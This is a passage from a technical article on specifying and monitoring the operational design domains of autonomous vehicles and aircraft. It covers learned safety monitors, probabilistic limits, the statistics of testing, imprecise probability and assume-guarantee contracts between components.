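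With these approximations, an "inside" verdict is safe if the shape contains all the possible states and the program does not make the permitted region larger than it is. A crude shape then leads to more undecided verdicts, but not to an unsafe state being declared safe.

### Learning a limit over what the system can observe

Engineers can calculate a boundary from the stopping-distance formula, but they have no such formula for the conditions in which a neural network misreads a camera image. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) instead learn the boundary from simulations, using only features the system can observe while running. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

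The researchers used a programming language called Scenic to describe a range of situations. The time of day ran from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of cases, and the aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. They ran 500 simulations, in which the aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. For each moment, they looked five time steps ahead and labelled the moment safe if the aircraft met this requirement in at least eight of the following ten steps. An algorithm then learned a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that predicts the label from the observable features.

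The first tree used the weather, the time and the aircraft's starting position. It mostly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added skid marks to the monitor's features and gave it data from the last ten time steps. The new monitor switched to a safe controller after a long stretch of skid marks, and the aircraft returned to the centreline.

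This is good evidence that a missing attribute can make a learned boundary wrong and that studying the remaining failures can reveal what is missing, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would work on a real aircraft. The simulator supplied the information about skid marks, whereas a real aircraft would need a runway map or another sensor. Torfah and colleagues advise against basing the monitor on the camera images, because the monitor is meant to check a network that relies on them. The time of day is also only a stand-in for the shadow, which would fall differently at the same hour on a runway pointing in another direction.

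Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, gives a stricter definition from the group's later work. A sequence of observations is inside the ODD only if the system stays safe for the next d time steps under every history that could have produced those observations. This is the robust set again, with the whole hidden history replacing grip. The horizon d has to be long enough for the response to work. A car at 30 m/s with poor grip takes 13 s to stop, including the reaction time, so a monitor that predicts a collision only 5 s ahead leaves too little time to prevent it by braking.

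Training data rarely satisfy this definition exactly. Suppose two simulated cars travel at 30 m/s in 200 m of visibility, and only the one with poor grip crashes. If the monitor can't observe grip, the runs look identical but have different labels. Torfah and colleagues describe two ways to resolve the conflict. Labelling both runs unsafe follows the strict definition, but they warn that it produces very conservative monitors. Averaging the outcomes gives a less cautious monitor, which may approve situations that sometimes end in a crash.

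In the later framework, engineers also improve the monitor in rounds. They run it in simulation, add its missed dangers and false alarms to the training data, and retrain it. Cluitmans tried a variation of this in three simulated scenarios, in which a car had to avoid a parked one and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, the car had very few collisions and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex ones, the trees fitted the training examples too closely and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified. This bachelor's thesis simulated only two cars, so real traffic would probably be harder still.

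Testing in simulation does not prove that the monitor is correct either. With 500 fresh, independent simulations, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees only that the measured error rate is within about six percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence, and only for situations like those simulated. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, instead check their learned monitors against a probabilistic model of the system. They argue that a related method based on sampled tests gives much weaker guarantees. Their stronger guarantee still depends on the model being accurate.

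### Odd rules from a parking simulation

The valet parking study by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance shows what can go wrong with learned limits. They used decision trees to refine the boundaries of their attributes from simulation data, and they published seven of the resulting rules. Several are hard to explain physically:

- When the sun angle is at most 0.19, vehicle lighting of up to 60.48 lux is inside the ODD and brighter lighting is outside.
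- At speeds above 56.64 km/h with rain above 1.84, a fog value of up to 2,615 is inside and a higher value is outside. The paper's table measures fog as visibility in metres, so this rule would allow the car to drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air.
- One rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h at higher sun angles. Another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if there is little rain, so a car at 60 km/h is both inside and outside.

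The contradiction may be a printing error. If the rule that excludes higher speeds was meant to stop at 56.64 km/h, the two rules no longer conflict. But the car could then drive at 40 or 60 km/h but not at 50, which makes little sense for a system that has to brake for pedestrians. The rules also have a gap. At speeds up to 56.64 km/h, none of them covers fog values above 4,828, so under a restrictive default the car could not park itself on a clear day.

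A rule can look strange and still be right. Bright headlights can make it harder to see in fog, because droplets scatter the light back towards the camera. TaxiNet's first monitor also seemed backwards, raising more alarms in clear weather than in very cloudy weather. In that case, the researchers could see the shadow causing the errors, and retraining the network on images from those conditions eliminated the shadow's influence. The parking rules have no comparable explanation or follow-up test, and the paper doesn't report how many simulations support each one. A learning algorithm picks thresholds that separate safe runs from unsafe ones, so if only a few runs combined heavy rain, high speed and good visibility, a single collision among them could produce the fog rule.

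Engineers can look for faulty rules by checking whether any become more permissive as conditions get worse. They should then run new simulations on both sides of each suspicious threshold, changing only the attribute it limits. If the effect disappears, they can delete the rule, but if it persists, it may come from a real weakness in the system or a fault in the simulator.

Decision trees also share the limitation of separate intervals. Each rule in an ordinary tree describes a box, so a tree can only approximate the stopping curve with steps. Torfah and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm a template that combines several measurements and compares the result with a threshold. For the car, the obvious template is the stopping margin, which would let the algorithm produce far fewer strange rules.

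### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

A rule that covers every possible value of a hidden condition will also exclude safe situations. At 30 m/s, the robust set requires 210 m of visibility on a road where 120 m may be enough. Torfah and colleagues argue that monitors designed never to miss a danger are generally too conservative and raise so many alarms that people start to ignore them. They prefer to allow both false alarms and missed dangers, but penalise missed dangers more heavily. For TaxiNet, the heavier penalty led to more false alarms but fewer misjudged situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

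When a monitor switches controllers automatically, as TaxiNet's does, people can't disregard it as they could a warning, so needless alarms reduce performance instead of being ignored. For the car in moderate fog, with 200 m of visibility, not knowing the grip reduces speed by less than 1 m/s, provided that the car can slow down and doesn't have to stop. The loss is larger in thicker fog. At 100 m, the robust limit is 20 m/s, while a car known to have good grip could safely drive at 27 m/s.

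Better information can relax the limit without adding risk. If the road operator confirmed that deceleration would be at least 4 m/s², the visibility required at 30 m/s would fall from 210 to 142.5 m. Assuming that low visibility and poor grip rarely occur together would also relax the limit, but this is much riskier because fog can leave a road wet or icy.

Learned regions can also be too cautious because they may exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold to exclude at most 10% of new points resembling the recorded data. Over 99% of the test points their method accepted were inside the ODD. But it rejected 41% of the test points inside the known ODD for the vertical collision-avoidance system, and 54% for the horizontal one, mainly because the recorded data didn't cover large parts of either ODD. Recording data in those parts would reduce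 wrong rejections.

A worst-case rule can also be less safe than it appears, because it covers only the values engineers included. On ice, deceleration may be as low as 1 m/s², and a car at 30 m/s then needs 480 m to stop. The robust set for 2.5 to 5 m/s² is therefore dangerously permissive on ice, even though it is too strict on most days. Extending the range to 1 m/s² would make the car safe on ice, but in 200 m of visibility it would have to stay below about 19 m/s even on dry roads, unless it could rule out ice. Engineers have to decide how unlikely a condition must be before they leave it out, and a range of values doesn't record that decision.

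## What changes when the specification states probabilities?

A specification can use a probability to set how unlikely a condition has to be before engineers leave it out. For example, it could require the car to be safe in 99.99% of the minutes it drives, including icy ones, instead of at every level of grip. But "probability" can mean several things, and confusing two of them can make an answer wrong by a factor of 20.

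### Three probabilities for one limit

The car with the 200 m visibility limit needs a separate number for each of these questions:

| Question | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a condition occur in service? | P(condition) | Visibility is below 200 m in 0.1% of the minutes the car drives |
| Is the car inside its ODD now? | P(inside given readings) | 84% after a single reading of 215 m |
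| Will the system fail in this condition? | P(failure given condition) | At 210 m, the car misses one unlit trailer in 50 |

The first and third examples are invented. A better visibility sensor would change only the second number, and retraining the object detector would change only the third. Moving the car to a foggier region would change the first two numbers, the second because a reading near the limit is less trustworthy where fog is common.

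The overall failure rate depends on the first and third numbers together:

P(failure) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(failure given condition)

A manufacturer that quotes one failure rate for a feature has therefore assumed some mix of conditions, whether or not the specification contains one.

### How often does each condition occur?

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, shows how much the mix matters. Suppose that a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures:

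| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mix found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

If the customer was promised 90% accuracy in Germany, the first tester would accept the system for the wrong reason, and the second would wrongly reject it.

Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur and their attributes, and the extension adds how often they occur. The modeller first divides each attribute into classes, such as snow, heavy rain, rain and none for rainfall, so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class.

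Next, the modeller gives each attribute a marginal distribution, which is how often each class occurs regardless of the other attributes. Each season gets 25%. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so the modeller can enter its formula and let the program calculate the share of each class. If someone later splits "strong wind" into two classes, the program calculates the share of each.

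Marginal distributions don't show which conditions occur together, so the modeller also describes the dependencies. Some are logical, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are functional, such as a temperature curve that rises towards midday and then falls.

The program then has to find a joint distribution that fits all this. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, it would be snowing and warm 3% of the time. The rule against warm snow moves all the snow into the other 40%, so the chance of snow in cold weather rises from 5% to 12.5%. For the temperature curve, the program looks for the joint distribution p(T, t) that keeps both marginals and makes this sum as small as possible:

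sum over all T and t of |T − F(t)| × p(T, t)

Here t is the time of day, T is the temperature and F(t) is the temperature on the curve. This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve. Real temperatures scatter around any curve, so the modeller can add noise. The program then spreads some probability to neighbouring classes and rescales the result until the marginals are correct again.

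The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Engineers could write these tables by hand, but adding one class can change many of them, which becomes unmanageable in a large model. A program can draw test cases from the network. In Wiesbrock's railway model, it picks a type of line and then curves to suit it, so high-speed lines get gentler curves.

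Omitting a dependency can cause a larger error than misestimating a marginal probability. Suppose visibility is poor in 2% of minutes and grip is poor in 10%. If the two are independent, both are poor in 0.2% of minutes, but the same marginals allow anything from 0 to 2%. If fog usually comes with a wet or icy road, the true figure could approach 2%, ten times the estimate that assumes independence.

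The evidence for the method is still limited. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did much better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of classes without regard to how often they occur. A research project also used a simple railway model to generate scenes for testing an object detector. But the method has not yet had an in-depth trial on a real AI system, and many of the example model's distributions are uniform.

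### How many tests are enough?

Once the test cases follow the right mix, ordinary statistics can say when to stop testing. Wiesbrock gives two rules. The first sets the number of tests n by the precision required:

n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂

Here p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the largest acceptable error in it, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below the permitted rate p₀ minus d. If the permitted rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.5% and d is 0.4 percentage points, the rule requires about 1,200 tests.

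This rule doesn't work when no test fails, because p̂ = 0 makes the required number of tests zero. An exact calculation shows that 299 tests in a row must pass to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

The second rule limits two risks, α for rejecting a system with a satisfactory failure rate p and β for accepting one whose rate is p₀:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

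The values z₁ and z₂ correspond to α and β, and both are 1.64 for risks of 5%. Wiesbrock suggests planning for a true failure rate of half the permitted one:

| Permitted failure rate | Expected failure rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | About 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 31,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million | About 3.2 billion |

The last row uses the failure rate from an example in which a train must detect people on the track. Nobody can stage billions of detection tests on a real railway, and simulated tests help only if the simulator is realistic.

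Engineers can also correct the results of old tests that used the wrong mix by weighting each class's results by how often that class occurs in service. Both testers would then get about 90.7% for the classifier. But the first tester photographed only 100 dogs, so the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right mix. The first tester would need about three times as many pictures to match that precision. Weighting also can't make up for a class that nobody tested.

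An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the groups are equally common, the average just about meets a limit of one in 100 million, even though people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group separately, and each group needs enough tests of its own.

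### Is the car inside its ODD now?

A probabilistic limit for the running car takes the form

P(inside given readings) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the largest acceptable chance that the car is outside its ODD. JCGM (2012), the measurement guide that OIML publishes, calls the left-hand side the conformance probability. With normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 15 m, these are the lowest single readings that pass, rounded up to the next metre:

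| Required probability | Lowest reading that passes |
|---|---|
| 84% | 215 m |
| 95% | 225 m |
| 99% | 235 m |
| 99.9% | 247 m |

Each row is just a guard band of a different width. The table assumes a flat prior, meaning that every visibility was equally likely before the reading. JCGM accepts something close to this when earlier information is "meagre" compared with the measurement. A forecast, as in the earlier example, or a warning from a vehicle ahead can change the probability for the same reading, and a fixed guard band would not reflect that change.

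The specification also has to state the period to which δ applies. If a car makes 100 decisions to continue during a journey, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 63%. A 1% limit for the whole journey is therefore far stricter than a 1% limit for each decision.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks the ODD once a minute. The car is outside in 0.1% of minutes. The monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those, and also in 2% of the minutes when the car is inside. Over a million minutes, this gives:

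| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car outside its ODD | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Car inside its ODD | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

Only 990 of the 20,970 alarms, or 4.7%, are correct. The 99% in the monitor's data sheet is the chance of an alarm given an exit, but the car's occupants want to know the chance of an exit given an alarm. The two differ by a factor of 21 because minutes inside the ODD are so common that a small share of them produces most of the alarms.

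An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of an exit from 0.1% to 4.7%. Whether that justifies stopping depends on how the consequences of stopping compare with those of driving on. When there is no alarm, an exit occurs in only about one minute in 98,000.

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the 4.7% chance that an alarm is right. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% would raise that chance to 50%. Waiting for a second alarm would raise it to 71% if the errors in the two checks were independent. But if a wet lens causes half of all false alarms to repeat, two alarms in a row are right only 9% of the time.

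The share of correct alarms also changes with the weather. In a foggy month when the car is outside its ODD in 10% of minutes, 85% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. A manufacturer that measured the share in that month and published it as the figure for the whole year would mislead its customers.

### How likely is failure in these conditions?

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance try to answer this question while their valet parking system is running. They start with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, back to its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. They turn each event into a variable in a Bayesian network and each gate into a table of probabilities. Experts usually provide the initial probabilities, and data from operation or simulation can refine them later.

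While the car drives, the program enters the observed weather, road type and speed into the networks and calculates from these the probability of the outcome of interest. The networks also include how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were, and how uncertain the object detector is. The method estimates that uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary.

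In the paper's example, "rainy" enters the network as a fact when the system detects rain, which ignores the chance that the rain sensor is wrong. Suppose that it rains 10% of the time and the sensor is right 95% of the time, in both rain and dry weather. The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% otherwise. When the sensor reports rain, the chance that it is raining is only 68%, so the risk of missing a pedestrian is 1.4%, lower than the 2% that the program would calculate. When the sensor reports dry weather, the risk is about 0.11%, slightly higher than the program's 0.1%. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error, and although the underestimate is small here, it grows if the sensor often misses rain. Engineers can fix this by adding the sensor reading to the network as a separate variable that depends on the weather.

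The researchers demonstrated the network in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather as the car drove. The program could calculate a score while the simulation ran, but the demonstration doesn't show that the score is right. The paper doesn't compare the scores with how often the detector missed pedestrians, so they mostly reflect the experts' opinions. If the scores were well calibrated, the detector would work in about 80% of the moments that scored 0.8.

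Another design estimates the chance of being outside the intended conditions separately from the chance of failure within them. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes this design as an "uncertainty wrapper", a program that surrounds a model. A decision tree uses factors such as rain or a dirty lens to divide the intended conditions into areas with similar failure rates. The wrapper then estimates the rate for each area from representative data not used to build the tree. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) groups the wrapper with conformal prediction, a method that outputs a range of answers with a guaranteed rate of including the correct one, because both can offer statistical guarantees without access to the model's internals.

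*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) combines the two probabilities in a simple bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given inside) × (1 − P(outside)) + P(outside)

The bound treats every moment outside the intended conditions as a failure, since nobody has tested the system there. If our car fails in 0.1% of cases inside its ODD, the bound is about 16% at a reading of 215 m and about 0.2% at 247 m. Almost all of the 16% comes from the chance that the car is outside its ODD. That figure is far too pessimistic if the feature still works well at 195 m, but the engineers would need tests below the limit to justify a lower one.

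### Does a failure rate carry over to other weather?

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how well a safeguard tuned in one condition worked in another. Their system detects cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and rejects detections it is too uncertain about. They set the rejection threshold so that no more than a stated share of accepted detections were wrong. They then applied the same threshold at a greater distance, in rain, or with a different dataset and detector.

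The data could show that the target still held, show that it did not, or leave the question undetermined. When every frame was counted as a separate piece of evidence, some thresholds failed after moving from near to far objects and from clear weather to rain. A common summary score, which measures how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, did not fall in rain, so it gave no warning. The thresholds that did meet the target limit after a move also rejected most of the correct detections, which would be unsafe because the car would ignore most of the vehicles around it.

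But frames from one drive show much the same scene, so they aren't independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither dataset was large enough to show that any of their target limits held, and no failure was statistically established either. With a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the exact calculation above would require at least 299 independent recordings for each condition, even if none contained an error, and however many frames each recording had.

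### Where do the numbers come from?

The most basic objection to probabilistic limits is that the numbers are often guesses. Weather statistics can provide decent marginal probabilities for rain, but the probability of an unlit trailer standing in fog is much harder to find. An expert who has to fill in a table will still write down a number, and it can look as precise as one based on measurements.

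Rare errors are especially hard to estimate because measuring typical errors, which is easy, gives almost no information about the extremes. Suppose the visibility sensor's error usually has a standard deviation of 15 m, but one reading in 100 comes from a faulty state in which the standard deviation is 60 m. A reading of 275 m is five of the usual standard deviations above the 200 m limit. Under a normal model that ignores the faulty state, the chance that actual visibility is below the limit is about one in 3.5 million. With the faulty state included, it is about one in 950. A laboratory that took 100 independent readings would have a 37% chance of never seeing the faulty state.

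Correlation can also weaken the evidence from long records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident an assessor can be in a safety monitor after a long run without errors. If the assessor is certain that the monitor's decisions are independent, confidence keeps rising as the run gets longer. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without errors may mean that the monitor is good, or that conditions stayed easy, such as a thousand hours on clear roads, which provide little evidence of how the monitor performs in fog.

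Conditions also change after the tests. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* uses the example of a detector for German stop signs, whose intended conditions no longer hold if the car crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its signs. Salako and Muhammad restrict their basic results to periods between major changes in the software or its surroundings.

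Omitting probabilities doesn't avoid these problems, because leaving ice out of a range is also a guess about how likely ice is, and nobody can check that guess. The objections are a better argument against relying on a single distribution when the evidence fits many than against stating probabilities at all.

### Using a set of distributions

Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of them, known as a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the idea to the work of Peter Walley and Isaac Levi. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the approach where data are scarce or conflicting.

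The visibility sensor is a natural case. Laboratory tests can establish the distribution of its random error, say a standard deviation of 10 m, but the manufacturer may have no idea which offsets between −10 and +10 m are common. So the set contains one distribution for every possible offset. With a flat prior for visibility, the probability that it is at least 200 m is:

| Readings | Lower probability | Upper probability |
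|---|---|---|
| One reading of 205 m | 31% | 93% |
| One reading of 215 m | 69% | 99% |
| Mean of 205 m over 100 readings | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Mean of 215 m over 100 readings | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A single reading of 215 m gave 84% under the simple normal model, and the set shows how much that figure depended on the assumed offset. To guarantee 95% for every possible offset, the car would need a single reading of about 227 m.

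In the third row, more data have made the interval wider. Averaging removes almost all the error except the offset, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether this sensor reads more than 5 m too high. If the manufacturer assumed that all offsets were equally likely, it would get 75%, which might be a fair figure for the whole fleet but not for any one car.

Assessors can treat their prior beliefs in the same way. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor makes at most one error in 10,000 decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that it makes at most one in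 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one error in 10,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000. After n independent decisions without an error, the confidence is at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 830 decisions, whatever the rest of the assessor's prior looks like.

The guarantee covers only the uncertainty included in the set. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew whether an error was a missed danger or a false alarm with assessors who knew only that an error had occurred. After one error, the less-informed assessors could regain 95% confidence with enough further successes. In one of the better-informed cases, no number of successes was enough, because the assessor's beliefs allowed for an acceptable monitor that almost never made that type of error. Although the less detailed analysis was conservative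 about the prior, it was dangerously optimistic because its data omitted the type of error. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly lets the assessor include doubts about whether the tests were independent.

Sets can also produce intervals that are too wide to be useful. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives the example of a robot that succeeds in each move with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that two moves both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81, and for ten moves it is between 0.006 and 0.35. If the visibility set included every possible prior, the interval would stay at 0 to 100% after any reading from a sensor with normally distributed error, since a prior that is certain of 150 m stays certain. Someone still has to exclude some distributions, and the bounds they choose can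 be as arbitrary as a single prior. But a defensible range is often easier to find than a defensible number. Weather records might well show that fog occurs in less than 1% of minutes, even if they don't establish that the figure is 0.1%.

The car needs a further rule to act on a probability interval, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out for credal sets in general. If the requirement is 95% and the car has a single reading of 215 m, a rule based on the lower probability would make it stop, while one based on the upper probability would let it drive on.

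## How do contracts between components carry an uncertain condition?

Different companies may build a car's visibility sensor, the monitor that reads it and the planner that chooses the speed. The sensor's supplier knows about the 30 m error, but the engineers who design the monitor and planner have to allow for it. The supplier can pass that information on in an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets.

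### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

Albert Benveniste and colleagues set out the theory in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) and later in a monograph, *Contracts for System Design*. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible history of all the variables, such as the visibility, the reading and the car's speed. A contains the behaviours in which the assumptions hold, and G those in which the guarantees hold. We can also treat a component M as the set of behaviours it allows. It satisfies the contract if

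M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract requires nothing of the component outside A, so engineers can add every behaviour outside A to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. This "saturated" form makes the other definitions shorter.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For saturated contracts, C₂ refines C₁ if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

Suppose the original sensor guarantees an error of at most 30 m if its lens is clean. A replacement that guarantees an error of at most 20 m with a clean or lightly splashed lens refines that contract, so engineers can fit it without analysing the rest of the car again. A sensor that guarantees at most 10 m of error, but only in dry air, is more accurate but doesn't refine the contract, because it assumes dry air and the original doesn't.

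Composition gives the contract for two connected components. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states it for saturated contracts as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second half of A lets one component's guarantee meet another's assumption. Behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂ can't occur if both components satisfy their contracts, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them.

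If the composed contract refines the contract for the whole system, any components that satisfy their own contracts will together satisfy the system's. Engineers can check the refinement before anyone builds the components.

### Three contracts for the 200 m limit

Let v be the true visibility and r the sensor's reading. The contracts for the car are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
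| Sensor | The lens is clean | r is within 30 m of v |
| Monitor | r is within 30 m of v | An alarm whenever v is below 200 m |
| Planner | An alarm whenever v is below 200 m | A safe response whenever v is below 200 m |
| Whole system | The lens is clean | A safe response whenever v is below 200 m |

The monitor applies the guard band from earlier, raising its alarm at any reading r below 230 m. If v is below 200 m and the error is at most 30 m, then r ≤ v + 30 < 230, so the alarm sounds and the monitor satisfies its contract.

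To check the whole chain, write L for "the lens is clean", E for "the error is within 30 m", W for "the alarm sounds whenever it should" and R for "the response is safe whenever it needs to be". In saturated form, the three guarantees are

L ⇒ E, E ⇒ W, W ⇒ R

Together they imply L ⇒ R, which is the system's guarantee. The system contract assumes only L, so we must also show that L is enough to satisfy the composed contract's assumption, A. If L is true and all three guarantees hold, then E and W are true, and every component's assumption is met. If L is true and some guarantee fails, the behaviour satisfies the second half of the formula for A. L is therefore enough in both cases, and the only requirement on the surroundings is that the lens stays clean.

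*Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that calculates compositions like this. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) explains that the main task is to eliminate the internal variables that connect the components. For the car, this removes the reading and the alarm, leaving a contract about the lens, the visibility and the response.

The refinement check also catches mismatches. If the supplier switches to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 40 m, a true value of 195 m could read as 235 m, and the alarm would not sound. The sensor's guarantee no longer implies the monitor's assumption, so the check fails at the design stage.

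"Whenever" also implies a timing requirement. Suppose the sensor takes one reading per second while visibility falls by 1 m per second. A reading of 230.4 m, taken when the true visibility is 200.4 m, doesn't trigger the alarm. Visibility then falls to 199.5 m in 0.9 s, before the next reading. The monitor needs a threshold of 231 m to allow for the fall between readings. The planner's contract should also state how much warning the planner needs.

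### How the chain fails silently

Now suppose dirt on the lens makes the sensor read 260 m when the true visibility is 180 m. No alarm sounds, and the car keeps driving in fog that is too thick for it.

Every component still satisfied its contract. The sensor's contract required nothing because the lens was dirty. The error was 80 m, so the monitor's contract required nothing either. The planner's contract covered only cases in which the alarm works. Even the whole system satisfied its contract, which also assumes a clean lens.

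The engineers can add a component that checks the lens and have the monitor raise an alarm when the check reports dirt. The system then assumes only that the check detects any dirt that could push the error above 30 m. This assumption is weaker because it holds automatically when the lens is clean, so the new system contract refines the old one. The change causes extra false alarms when the check reports dirt that isn't there or doesn't matter.

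### Adding up the chances of failure

A hard bound of 30 m doesn't suit a sensor that occasionally exceeds it. Researchers have adapted contracts to handle probabilities in two main ways, since at least *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008).

One is to put the probability inside the assumptions and guarantees, as Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, do. Their basic statement has the form

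P(μ ≤ 0) ≥ p

where μ is a quantity that should not exceed zero. For the sensor, μ would be the size of the error minus 30 m, and p could be 95%. The normally distributed sensor from earlier satisfies this, because its error is within 30 m about 95.4% of the time.

The monitor's engineers can use only what the contract states. It states that the error exceeds 30 m at most 5% of the time, so they can guarantee an alarm with a probability of 95% when visibility is below 200 m. The full error distribution would support 97.7%, because only readings that are too high prevent an alarm. The contract omits the distribution, which keeps the interface simple but leaves the engineers with the weaker guarantee.

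Li, Nuzzo and colleagues argue that deterministic contracts tend to produce overly conservative designs because they must cover every uncertain behaviour. Their method turns contract checks into optimisation problems that standard software can solve. Many probability statements have no exact formula, so the method uses approximations that err in a known direction. If a stricter version of a contract can be satisfied, so can the original, but the original may still be satisfiable when the stricter version is not.

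The other way is to keep the contract itself free of probabilities and state how often it holds. The failure probabilities then add up along the chain. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances:

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃)

The chance that at least one component breaks its contract is at most the sum of the components' individual probabilities of doing so. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because any overlap between them makes the true figure smaller than the sum. Suppose that on any one journey the sensor breaks its contract with a probability of 0.1%, the monitor 0.01% and the planner 0.1%. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most 0.21%. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.20988%, so assuming independence barely lowers the figure when failures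 are rare.

A backup component helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the component it backs up. If two visibility sensors each exceed their error bound 1% of the time, and do so independently, both will exceed it together 0.01% of the time. If they aren't independent, for example because the same spray covers both lenses, that figure could be as high as 1%, in which case the second sensor adds nothing.

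The 0.21% also excludes the risk from a dirty lens. The sensor's contract assumes a clean lens, and a contract counts as satisfied when its assumption is false, so a journey with a dirty lens can't violate it. To put an upper limit on the chance that the car responds unsafely, engineers have to add the chance that the lens is dirty to the 0.21%. If the lens is dirty on 0.5% of journeys and nothing checks it, the total is up to 0.71%, and the lens accounts for 70% of that.

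### Combining proofs, promises and tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the addition rule to systems that contain learned components. Its main example is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings, so if two of them are within the error bound, the result is too.

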